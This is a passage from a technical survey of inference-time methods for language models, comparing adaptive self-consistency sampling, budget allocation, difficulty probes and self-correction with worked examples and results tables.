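How much this reduces sampling depends on how often a model's samples give the same answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed an average of 10.0 samples per problem instead of 40, while Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, needed 21.7. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for either model. Aggarwal and colleagues also applied the method to code by running each program on a set of test inputs and counting matching outputs as votes. The average number of samples fell from 312.5 to 173.6, and accuracy rose from 35.2% to 35.6%.

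*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler rule, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency. It draws samples in windows, usually of five. When all the answers in a window match, so that the window's answer entropy is zero, it stops and returns that answer. If no window agrees before the samples run out, it takes a vote over all of them.

With a limit of forty samples, if a model gives one answer 95% of the time, all five answers in a window agree 77% of the time, and the method uses 6.5 samples on average. If the model splits its answers 60/30/10, all five agree only 8% of the time, and the average is about 30. With GPT-4, Li and colleagues cut the average from 40 samples to 8.0 on GSM8K and, using windows of eight, from 64 to 42.4 on MATH, with no change in accuracy on either. Early stopping saves the fewest samples on problems that are hard for the model. Llama-2-7B,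 which solved less than 8% of the MATH problems, still used an average of 62.5 of its 64 samples.

Li and colleagues argue that stopping early rarely changes which answer wins the vote. An answer other than the model's most common one has a probability of at most one half, and they calculate that all eight samples in a window would agree on such an answer at most about 0.2% of the time. This estimate relies on a normal approximation and covers only one window. The exact limit is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, and the chance can reach about 3% over eight windows. With windows of five, it can reach 3% for each window. These worst cases require two answers with nearly equal probability, though, and then the result of even the full vote is almost random, so stopping early loses little.

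Drawing fewer samples can use more tokens. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Adaptive-Consistency with Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 drew 36.7 samples per problem instead of 40 but processed about 42,400 tokens instead of 35,600. This is probably because each new request has to include the problem text again, while a single request can return all 40 samples.

Both stopping rules give every vote the same weight. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a successor, ReASC, that accounts for the model's confidence in each solution. Its first stage filters out some problems, and its second stage adds up confidence-weighted evidence on the rest until the evidence is strong enough to stop sampling. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B, ReASC used about 70% less compute than a standard vote.

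The paper also isolates the effect of the weights by comparing them with plain counts on the problems that remain after the first stage. For Llama-3.2-3B, weighting reduced computation by 34% on GSM8K and 24% on MATH, but accuracy fell by 0.7 and 0.6 points. This fits with Althoubi's finding that confidence weights almost never make the vote more accurate.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests also using the probabilities from which the model draws its final answer. If a solution ends with 55% on one option and 45% on another, a plain count records a full vote for whichever option the model draws. A rule that used both probabilities might stop sampling sooner, but many commercial interfaces don't provide them.

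### Sharing a fixed budget across a batch

With early stopping, nobody knows the total cost until every problem has finished. Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation, which Nguyen published in May 2026, sets the total in advance and works in four steps:

1. Draw K samples on every problem and compute the answer entropy H, divided by log K.
2. Convert H into an assumed chance that a single sample is correct, p = exp(−H/τ), where τ is an adjustable setting that is normally 1.
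3. Hand out the remaining samples one at a time, each to the problem with the largest expected gain in coverage, p(1 − p)^m, where m is the number of samples that the problem already has.
4. Take a majority vote on each problem over all its samples, including the first K.

Take three problems, a total of fifteen samples and K = 3. The first step uses nine samples and leaves six. Suppose the three problems split their first votes 3–0, 2–1 and 1–1–1:

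| First votes | H | Assumed p | Gain from 4th, 5th, 6th, 7th and 8th sample | Extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2–1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.048, 0.021, 0.009, 0.004, 0.002 | 2 |
| 1–1–1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.093, 0.059, 0.037, 0.023, 0.015 | 4 |

The six largest gains are 0.093, 0.059, 0.048, 0.037, 0.023 and 0.021, so the problems end up with three, five and seven samples. Nguyen proves that this greedy procedure gives the best possible coverage if the assumed values of p are correct.

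By default, Nguyen uses two initial samples. H can then only be 0 or 1, so every problem whose two answers differ has the same assumed p of 0.37. Each extra sample lowers the expected gain from the next one on that problem, so the procedure gives samples to the disagreeing problems in turn. Whatever the value of τ, it therefore follows the same rule as the earlier sixteen-sample example. It stops sampling problems whose two answers match and splits the remaining samples evenly among the others. More initial samples would allow a finer ranking but leave fewer to allocate afterward. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, two initial samples worked best at every average budget up to twelve samples per problem.

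Converting H to p this way equates agreement with certain success. When H is 0, p is 1 and the calculated gain from another sample is zero. A problem whose first two answers match therefore never gets a third sample, however large the budget, even if both answers are wrong.

The conversion also sets p too high for problems with high entropy. With τ at 1, p never falls below 0.37, so the method cannot treat any problem as hopeless. This minimum is also above the value of p at which the gain from another sample peaks (1/3 after two samples, and lower after more). Among problems with equal numbers of samples, the next sample therefore always goes to the one with the highest entropy, much as in the rules that Bae criticised for giving the hardest problems the most samples.

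Nguyen tested the method on five open models and five sets of problems, with an average of four samples per problem. Two of the sets test competition mathematics, and the others test formal logic, school word problems and generated arithmetic. These are average accuracies over the five sets:

| Model | One sample | Uniform | Adaptive-Consistency | Nguyen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4% | 45.0% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
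| Llama3.2-3B | 41.8% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 59.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7% | 63.5% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 70.5% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 73.1% |

The average gain over uniform allocation was 2.3 points. For the three smaller models, nine of the fifteen comparisons were statistically significant. Adaptive-Consistency was slightly ahead on the two largest models. Nguyen suggests that a stronger model's first two answers match more often, so fewer problems receive extra samples.

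Adaptive-Consistency's usual threshold of 0.95 requires at least four samples on every problem, so for that comparison Nguyen chose a separate threshold for each model and problem set to bring the average down to four. An engineer with a new set of problems would have to guess that threshold.

The advantage over uniform allocation shrinks quickly as the budget grows. For the three smaller models, it averaged 2.5 points at four samples per problem, 1.3 at eight, 0.6 at twelve and zero at sixteen. At sixteen samples, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate with uniform allocation, at 65.4% against 64.3%. On GSM8K, its accuracy with Nguyen's method stayed at 92.7% from eight samples to sixteen, while uniform allocation rose from 92.0% to 93.9%. This would happen if some of the first pairs agreed on a wrong answer that a vote over more samples would have corrected.

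The breakdown by MATH level shows where the samples went. For Qwen2.5-7B, at an average of four samples per problem over all of MATH500:

| MATH level | Average samples | Uniform | Nguyen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 47.5% | 48.8% |

At level 1, the method saved more than a third of the samples, and the loss was equivalent to only one fewer problem solved in one of the three runs.

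Nguyen also compared agreement with annotated difficulty as a guide. For each problem, he found the smallest number of samples whose vote was correct, and counted the problem as under-sampled if it received fewer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 and the arithmetic set, agreement left 10.0% of problems under-sampled and annotated difficulty left 14.1%. (These figures exclude problems that the model did not solve within sixteen samples, which made up 40% of MATH500.)

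This result is weaker evidence for agreement than it appears, because the annotated rule did worse than uniform allocation on both sets. The rule used a fixed schedule, from one sample at MATH level 1 to six at level 5. On MATH500, it left 15.5% of problems under-sampled, compared with 13.1% for uniform allocation. A better use of the same labels might have come closer to agreement.

### Aiming at the result of a very large vote

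In *PETS*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) also divide a budget across problems, but they aim to match the answer that a vote over infinitely many samples would give. In practice, they use a vote over 64 samples as the target. The self-consistency rate is the share of problems on which a smaller vote matches this target. It requires no answer key and directly measures what extra votes can achieve.

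PETS takes its method for a complete batch from research on crowdsourcing, where an organiser pays several people to label each item and wants to spend the next payment where it will help most. It treats each sampled solution as a worker and each problem as an item. It estimates every problem's answer distribution and tracks the uncertainty in that estimate. At each step, it samples the problem where a favourable result would most increase the chance of identifying the model's most common answer.

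When questions arrive one at a time, the method draws four samples for each and uses how the answers split to decide how many more to draw. A 4–0 split, a 2–2 split and four different answers may each lead to a different number. The method sets these numbers in advance, using answers sampled on about 30 earlier questions.

On GPQA, with the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the batch method needed 2,780 samples to match the 64-sample vote on every question, 75% fewer than the 11,013 needed by uniform allocation. The method for questions that arrive over time used up to 55% fewer samples on GPQA, but it did not always help elsewhere. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-30B, it needed 504 samples, compared with 415 for uniform allocation.

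Matching the large vote on every question is a strict target that makes uniform allocation look inefficient. Uniform allocation has to give every question as many samples as the closest vote requires, so a few near-ties can cause most of the sampling. After 2,780 samples, uniform allocation already matched the large vote on 96% of the GPQA questions, and its accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 69.7% for PETS. Across the five models that Liu and colleagues tested on GPQA, the batch method changed accuracy by between -0.2 and +1.0 points at equal compute.

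PETS did badly in Nguyen's tests at four samples per problem. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it averaged 40.0%, slightly worse than taking a single sample. Nguyen attributes this to PETS drawing one sample per problem before it begins to adapt. By sixteen samples, PETS had matched or beaten Nguyen's method on all three smaller models. PETS can return to a problem whose first answers agreed, which may explain why it does better when more samples are available.

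Some allocators look similar but use an answer key to decide which problems to keep sampling. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) drops a problem once the key confirms one of its samples, then shows the model solutions to similar problems while it works on the rest. Its results measure coverage, so they do not show how well agreement among samples would work without the key.

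### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Predicting the benefit of extra samples from the problem text alone would remove the need for the first two samples. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues trained such predictors in *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024). For mathematics, they drew 128 samples on each of about 15,000 training problems, measured the share that were correct, and trained a lightly adapted copy of the model to predict that share. A greedy procedure then distributed the samples using the same gain formula as Nguyen's. It could give a problem no samples and return "I don't know" instead.

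On mathematics, this method matched the success rate of uniform allocation with 25–50% fewer samples when the average budget was eight or more samples per problem. On programming problems, it helped at smaller budgets but did worse than uniform allocation at larger ones. Half of the programming problems had a true success rate of zero, and Damani and colleagues found that predicting a 1% success rate for such a problem could lead the method to assign it many samples.

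For example, the formula can be applied to one problem with a predicted success chance of 30% and another with 1%. After ten samples on the first problem, the next sample has an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.0085, while the first sample on the second problem has an expected gain of 0.01. The procedure switches to the second problem and takes seventeen samples before the expected gain there drops below 0.0085. If the second problem's true success chance is zero, all seventeen are wasted. Grouping problems by predicted difficulty, with one budget for each group, fixed this because impossible problems then shared a group with ones that were merely unlikely to be solved.

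These experiments measured success with a checker that recognised any correct sample, using test cases for code and the answer key for mathematics. The savings could be much smaller if the answer were chosen by a vote instead. In a chat experiment where a reward model picked the best response, the method saved at most 10% of the samples on ordinary conversations.

Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency, from *Make Every Penny Count* (2024), has the model judge difficulty in words. According to Yoon and colleagues, the model first ranks the problems by difficulty, and the method then samples along the ranking to find the point where answers agree on several problems in a row. Problems on the easy side of that point get one sample each, and the rest get an adaptive vote.

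This preparation must be repeated for each new set of problems. With Gemma3-4B, it used about 4,900 tokens per problem on MATH500 and 17,400 on AIME. For Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2024, preparation and sampling together used 46,200 tokens per problem, more than the 42,300 for a plain forty-sample vote.

Yoon and colleagues replaced the ranking with a probe that reads the model's activations while it processes the problem. They trained it on MATH problems, with level 1 labeled easy and level 5 labeled hard. If the probe rates a new problem as easier than the average for its set, the model answers once. Otherwise, it samples answers five at a time until one answer has more than half the votes. Training took under three minutes, and each prediction takes about 0.6 seconds.

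On MATH500, the probe cut the average number of samples from 40 to 6.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2 for Gemma3-4B. Accuracy for the Qwen model rose from 66.7% to 69.6%, but the gain probably comes from a different run rather than the probe, because the other three adaptive methods all scored within 0.1 points of the forty-sample vote. The probe treats a problem as easy if it looks easier than the rest of the set, so even on AIME some problems get a single sample. And since the probe learned from human difficulty levels, it may give one sample to a problem that is easy for people but hard for the model.

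Yeom and colleagues avoid human labels by using their entropy probe. Their method, Flexible Self-Consistency, converts the predicted entropy H into a number of samples:

samples = 1 + (N − 1) × H / log N

Here N is the maximum number of samples, and the result is rounded to a whole number. With N = 40, the formula gives these allocations:

| Predicted answer distribution | Entropy | Samples |
|---|---|---|
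| One answer every time | 0 | 1 |
| Two equally likely answers | 0.69 | about 8 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.90 | about 10 |
| Ten equally likely answers | 2.30 | about 25 |

For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, this method used 75% fewer tokens than a forty-sample vote, compared with 63% fewer for Adaptive-Consistency. Accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for the full vote. Results on harder problems were more mixed. With Gemma-3-4B on GPQA, the method again used 75% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 28.2% to 26.2%. The method also cannot change the number of samples once it is set, so if the probe wrongly predicts no disagreement, the method produces only one answer and cannot detect the mistake.

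### Saving samples and raising accuracy

A claim such as "75% fewer samples" depends on the size of the vote in the comparison. Forty samples are far more than most easy problems need, so a smaller vote on every problem would also save a lot. The fair comparison is with uniform allocation at the same average cost, and Li and colleagues included it for early stopping:

| Model and problems | Average samples | Full vote | Early stopping | Uniform vote at the same cost |
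|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 8.0 | 89.29% | 89.29% | 89.07% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 42.4 | 60.32% | 60.32% | 59.98% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 14.7 | 85.69% | 85.67% | 84.82% |
| Llama-2-7B, StrategyQA | 11.0 | 63.15% | 63.01% | 61.19% |

StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of everyday reasoning. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, early stopping saved 80% of the samples. Giving every problem eight samples would have saved the same amount and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, so nearly all of the saving came from drawing fewer samples rather than from choosing where to draw them. Choosing where to sample helped the weaker models more, but still by less than two points.

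Yoon et al. and Yeom et al. compared their 2026 probe methods with forty-sample votes and other adaptive methods, but not with a uniform vote of six or seven samples. Their tables therefore do not show how much accuracy the smaller vote would have lost.

Early stopping and shared budgets have different stated aims, but both concentrate samples on problems where answers disagree. An early-stopping rule does this by sampling those problems for longer. When Nguyen set Adaptive-Consistency, an early-stopping method, to an average of four samples, it beat uniform allocation on all five models, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in how much control they give over the total number of samples.

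### Choosing between the methods

The methods also differ in how much they require before and during sampling:

| Method | Can the user fix the total cost? | Rounds of sampling | Are final answers enough? | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency | No, only a maximum | up to 40 | Yes | None |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | No, only a maximum | up to 8 | Yes | None |
| Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation | Yes | 2 | Yes | None |
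| PETS, complete batch | Yes | one sample at a time | Yes | None |
| PETS, arriving questions | On average | 2 | Yes | Samples on about 30 earlier questions |
| Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency | No | several on hard problems | Yes | Ranking and sampling for each problem set |
| Success predictor (Damani and colleagues) | Yes, for a batch | 1 | No | Training on samples marked right or wrong |
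| Entropy probe (Yeom and colleagues) | No, only a maximum | 1 | No | Training on 40 samples for each of 7,500 problems |
| Difficulty probe (Yoon and colleagues) | No | several on hard problems | No | Training on problems with difficulty levels |

Users of an early-stopping method can at least estimate how many samples it will need. Li and colleagues describe a scheme that draws one window of samples on every problem, uses the answers to predict the sample count and reliability for different window sizes and sample limits, and picks a combination that fits the budget.

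Extra rounds of sampling cause little delay when a server works on many problems at once. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, Nguyen measured 136 seconds for uniform allocation, 134 for his own method and 113 for Adaptive-Consistency. PETS took 1,815 seconds because it runs a simulation before choosing each sample. Extra rounds cause a longer delay for someone waiting for one answer. If a reasoning model takes a minute per solution, forty samples drawn in parallel finish in about a minute, but seven drawn one after another take seven minutes.

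Probes avoid most of that delay, but they need the model's activations, so they only work on models that the user can run directly. Through a commercial interface, the user can draw two samples in parallel, compare them and send a second request if they differ. On current evidence, this rule gives most of the benefit when the budget is four to eight samples per problem. With a larger budget, it makes sense to draw more than two samples before trusting agreement.

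Many commercial models also have a reasoning effort setting, which callers choose before a request runs, typically from levels such as none, low, medium, high and max. The setting controls how much the model reasons within an attempt, whereas the methods above measure answer entropy across attempts. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that higher effort often solved more tasks overall but failed some that lower effort had solved. On tasks solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

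## When does refinement turn correct answers into wrong ones?

Refinement lowers accuracy when it turns more correct answers into wrong ones than wrong answers into correct ones. This is most likely on problems the model usually answers correctly, because most of the answers being refined are already correct.

### The break-even accuracy

Let a be the share of answers that are correct before refinement. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong answers that refinement repairs, and the harm rate h is the share of correct answers that it spoils. Refinement then changes accuracy by

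(1 − a)r − ah

The two terms are equal when a = r/(r + h), so refinement pays only when the initial accuracy is below that value. With r = 0.20 and h = 0.05, the break-even accuracy is 0.80:

| Initial accuracy | Repaired per 100 problems | Spoiled per 100 problems | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 2 | +10 points |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 points |

This model is four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. But at 95% accuracy, it has nineteen correct answers for every wrong one, so refinement spoils more answers than it repairs. This is the main argument for not refining answers to easy problems.

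The argument uses the same r and h for easy and hard problems, but they may differ. Mistakes on hard problems are probably harder to repair. If r falls to 0.02 on hard problems while h stays at 0.05, the break-even accuracy drops to 29%, and refinement lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points even where the model starts at 40%. Low initial accuracy is therefore not enough to make refinement worthwhile.

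### Repeating the revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if a model revises its answers many times with the same two rates. Each round multiplies the gap between current accuracy and break-even accuracy by 1 − r − h. In the example above that factor is 0.75, so accuracy moves towards 80% from either side:

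| Rounds | Starting at 40% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 80.8% |

A model that starts above this limit falls towards it, although Yang and colleagues call it an upper bound. They tested the theory on eight models, using a prompt that asked the question again. Curves calculated from one round closely matched the accuracy measured over five rounds, and changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy. A developer with an answer key for some test problems could therefore estimate the effect of many rounds by running one.

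The rates are not always constant. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to five rounds of self-correction on questions in both free-form and multiple-choice versions. With free-form answers, most of the improvement came in the first round or two. Harmful changes then became more common, and accuracy levelled off or fell. If the rates were constant, accuracy that started below the break-even point could not rise and then fall, so the rates must have worsened where this happened. The answers that are still wrong after the first rounds are probably the hardest to correct. On the multiple-choice versions, the models seldom changed an answer in either direction.

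### Measured losses and gains

The best-known negative result comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The table shows accuracy before and after two rounds of this on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

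| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | CommonSenseQA before | CommonSenseQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

The models are long obsolete. All except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set, so GPT-4-Turbo's loss on GSM8K amounts to three questions. Still, every model lost accuracy on both sets. Earlier studies reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was correct, which makes the harm rate zero. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

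Self-correction can lower the accuracy of newer models too. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on college-level materials science problems. Self-correction spoiled 342 correct answers and fixed 233 wrong ones, for a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. The reported accuracies imply that it spoiled about 10% of the correct answers and fixed about 14% of the wrong ones. At those rates, self-correction lowers accuracy when models start above about 58%, and these models started at about 67%.

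Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The formula predicts this order, but a gate that sent only the hard questions to refinement would still have reduced the loss without producing any gain. However, the difficulty labels came from the length of six models' answers, so a gate based on disagreement might have chosen different questions.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured harm and recovery in 29 open models. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (judging whether correlations support a causal claim). The table shows six of the results, with break-even accuracies calculated from the paper's counts:

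| Model and task | Accuracy before | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | +25.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | +6.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92% | +11.2 |
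| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 89% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one turned far fewer correct answers into wrong ones but still lost accuracy, because it started at 89% and had few wrong answers to repair. Some of the smaller model's gain probably came from repairing answers that were cut off or in the wrong format. Its first-pass score of 17.4% suggests that it had many such answers, since the similar Llama-3-8B got 76.8% of its GSM8K attempts right in the samples that Bae replayed.

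Across the study, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. BoolQ may do worst because it has only two possible answers. If a model changed answers at random, its harm and recovery rates would be equal and the break-even accuracy would be 50%, well below most models' starting accuracy. A model that starts at 90% accuracy gains only if it is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one.

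The most favourable results come from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five models, and self-correction significantly raised accuracy or game scores on every benchmark when they pooled the models. One task, SAT, asks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. The others included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions. These rates for two of the models are calculated from the paper's counts, using the multiple-choice questions in BBEH and HLE:

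| Model and task | Accuracy before | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | +2.5 |
| Gemini Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | +3.0 |
| Gemini Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | +1.1 |
| Gemini Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | +1.2 |

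Only the SAT gains in this table are statistically significant. On SAT, a model can check an answer by substituting the values into the formula, so it rarely changes a correct one. Even Gemini Pro, which started at 97% accuracy, improved on SAT, which shows that high initial accuracy does no harm when h is zero. Across BBEH task types, self-correction also helped more where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated how easy the answers were to check.

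Self-correction raised Claude Haiku's accuracy on HLE even though the model changed 77% of its correct answers to wrong ones, because few of its first answers were correct. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. If the model had ignored its first answer and tried again with a 12% chance of success, it would have spoiled 88% of its correct answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. Those rates are close to the measured ones, so much of the recovery may have come from having another attempt. A new sample would give the same benefit without the critique. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with extra sampling.

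Huang and colleagues compared a plain majority vote with a debate in which three copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, the debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and the majority vote reached 88.2%.

### Why models abandon correct answers

Refinement usually turns a correct answer into a wrong one when the model finds a fault that isn't there. On MatSciBench, this accounted for 69.6% of the correct answers that became wrong. Another 8.7% came from needless changes to rounding or precision, and 6.9% from new calculation errors. The model also failed to find real faults, and 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were unchanged after revision. As Zhang and colleagues point out, checking a solution in materials science takes nearly as much knowledge as producing one.

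The wording of the prompt can make false criticism more likely, since an instruction to find the problems in an answer implies that there are some. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, one round of correction reduced Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the second prompt reduced accuracy more than the first.

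Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ by having eleven models revise the same first answers under each one. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least when a neutral instruction told the models to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Instructions that encouraged switching more strongly added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

A weak first prompt can also make refinement look better than it is. Huang and colleagues found that one reported gain on a writing task with a list of required concepts depended on such a prompt. When the first prompt gave clearer instructions, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

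Models are much better at fixing faults that someone has pointed out. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) graded answers to 1,000 problems from eleven fields against checklists. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1, although both are reasoning models. When the prompt listed the checklist items that an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of 79.7 points. This feedback came from the grading checklist itself, so the result shows that models can follow precise instructions but doesn't measure how well they would do with ordinary feedback.

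According to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, self-correction works when a model has had large-scale training for correction or gets reliable feedback from outside. A failed test on a program or an error from a calculator, for example, gives the model a reason to change its answer that doesn't depend on its own judgment.

A gate can keep revision from spoiling correct answers only if the first answer contains enough information to predict what revision will do. Zhang trained gates on features such as the model's confidence and the format of its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records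 do not confirm that every gate was tested on separate data. Ablations of MAgICoRe and a related method, CoFiCot, provide more direct tests by refining every problem.

### Refining many solutions before voting

A harmful change matters less if the revised solution is one vote among many. Suppose all eight sampled solutions to a problem are correct, and refinement independently has a 10% chance of making each one wrong. The vote is at risk only if at least four become wrong, which happens about 0.5% of the time. Refining a single correct solution would make the answer wrong 10% of the time.

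Isolated repairs are likewise outvoted, so refinement has to correct many solutions to change the result. The theory of Yang and colleagues also applies to a single problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and 30% of first drafts are correct. If r is 0.20 and h is 0.05, the correct share rises to 42.5% after one round and 51.9% after two, and a large vote changes from wrong to right. More samples without refinement would only have made the wrong result more certain. If the two rates are swapped, two rounds reduce a 70% correct share to 48.1%, and the vote changes from right to wrong.

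Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, tested this combination. They sampled eight solutions per problem, put each through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction, and then took a vote. The table compares it with a vote over eight unrefined solutions:

| Model | MATH500, plain vote | MATH500, refined vote | AMC, plain vote | AMC, refined vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
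| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 81.6% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 58.0% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2% | 65.8% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 56.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

Individual revisions were noisy, but harmful changes to the majority answer were limited, as expected from the argument about voting. The explicit critique also helped, raising Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 55.6% to 58.0%.

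These gains do not show that refinement uses compute better than sampling, because Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions and not the total compute. Four rounds of three steps add twelve calls to each solution, so with eight solutions the refined vote takes 104 calls per problem and the plain vote takes eight. More rounds did not reliably improve accuracy. On AMC, with eight solutions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 32.5% after four rounds and 27.5% after five, although that is a difference of only two answers out of 40.

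### A model trained to revise

Snell and colleagues found that easy questions benefited most from revision, which seems to contradict the advice not to revise them. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 that they had trained to revise answers to MATH problems. With 128 attempts per question, easy questions did best when the model made all the attempts in sequence, each revising earlier answers. Harder questions did best with a mixture of revisions and independent samples.

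Their explanation is that a first attempt at an easy question is often roughly right and needs only a local repair. On a hard question, the first attempt may use the wrong method, and an independent sample is more likely than a revision to find a different one.

Training is one reason for the different result. Snell and colleagues considered prompting largely ineffective for correcting mathematical reasoning, so they trained the model on examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They chose wrong answers whose text resembled the correct solution so that the model would learn to edit. But the examples never included a correct draft that the model should leave alone, and in use it turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones.

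The selection step limited the damage. The system kept every answer in the sequence and chose among them by a vote or with a verifier, rather than always returning the last revision. A correct third answer could therefore still win if the fourth was wrong. The harm rate in the break-even formula, by contrast, assumes that each revision replaces the draft.

Snell and colleagues defined "easy" relative to their base model. They drew 2,048 samples per question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model solved them, so the easiest group could include questions the model still failed fairly often. A gate based on answer entropy would usually skip refinement only if nearly all the samples agreed.

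Snell and colleagues also made a different comparison, giving every question the same number of attempts and asking how best to divide them between revision and independent sampling. Revision can be the best use of 128 attempts on an easy question even if one attempt would have been enough. By choosing the mixture for each difficulty group, they matched the accuracy of 256 independent samples with as few as 64 attempts, not counting the samples used to measure difficulty.

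### Revising or starting again

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) proposed a simple rule for choosing between revising a solution and sampling a new one. The method starts with four solutions and has the model revise each one, using the same prompt and greedy decoding every time. If a revision reproduces the solution exactly, further revisions would do the same, so the method keeps that solution's vote and draws a new sample instead of revising it again. This continues until the compute budget runs out.

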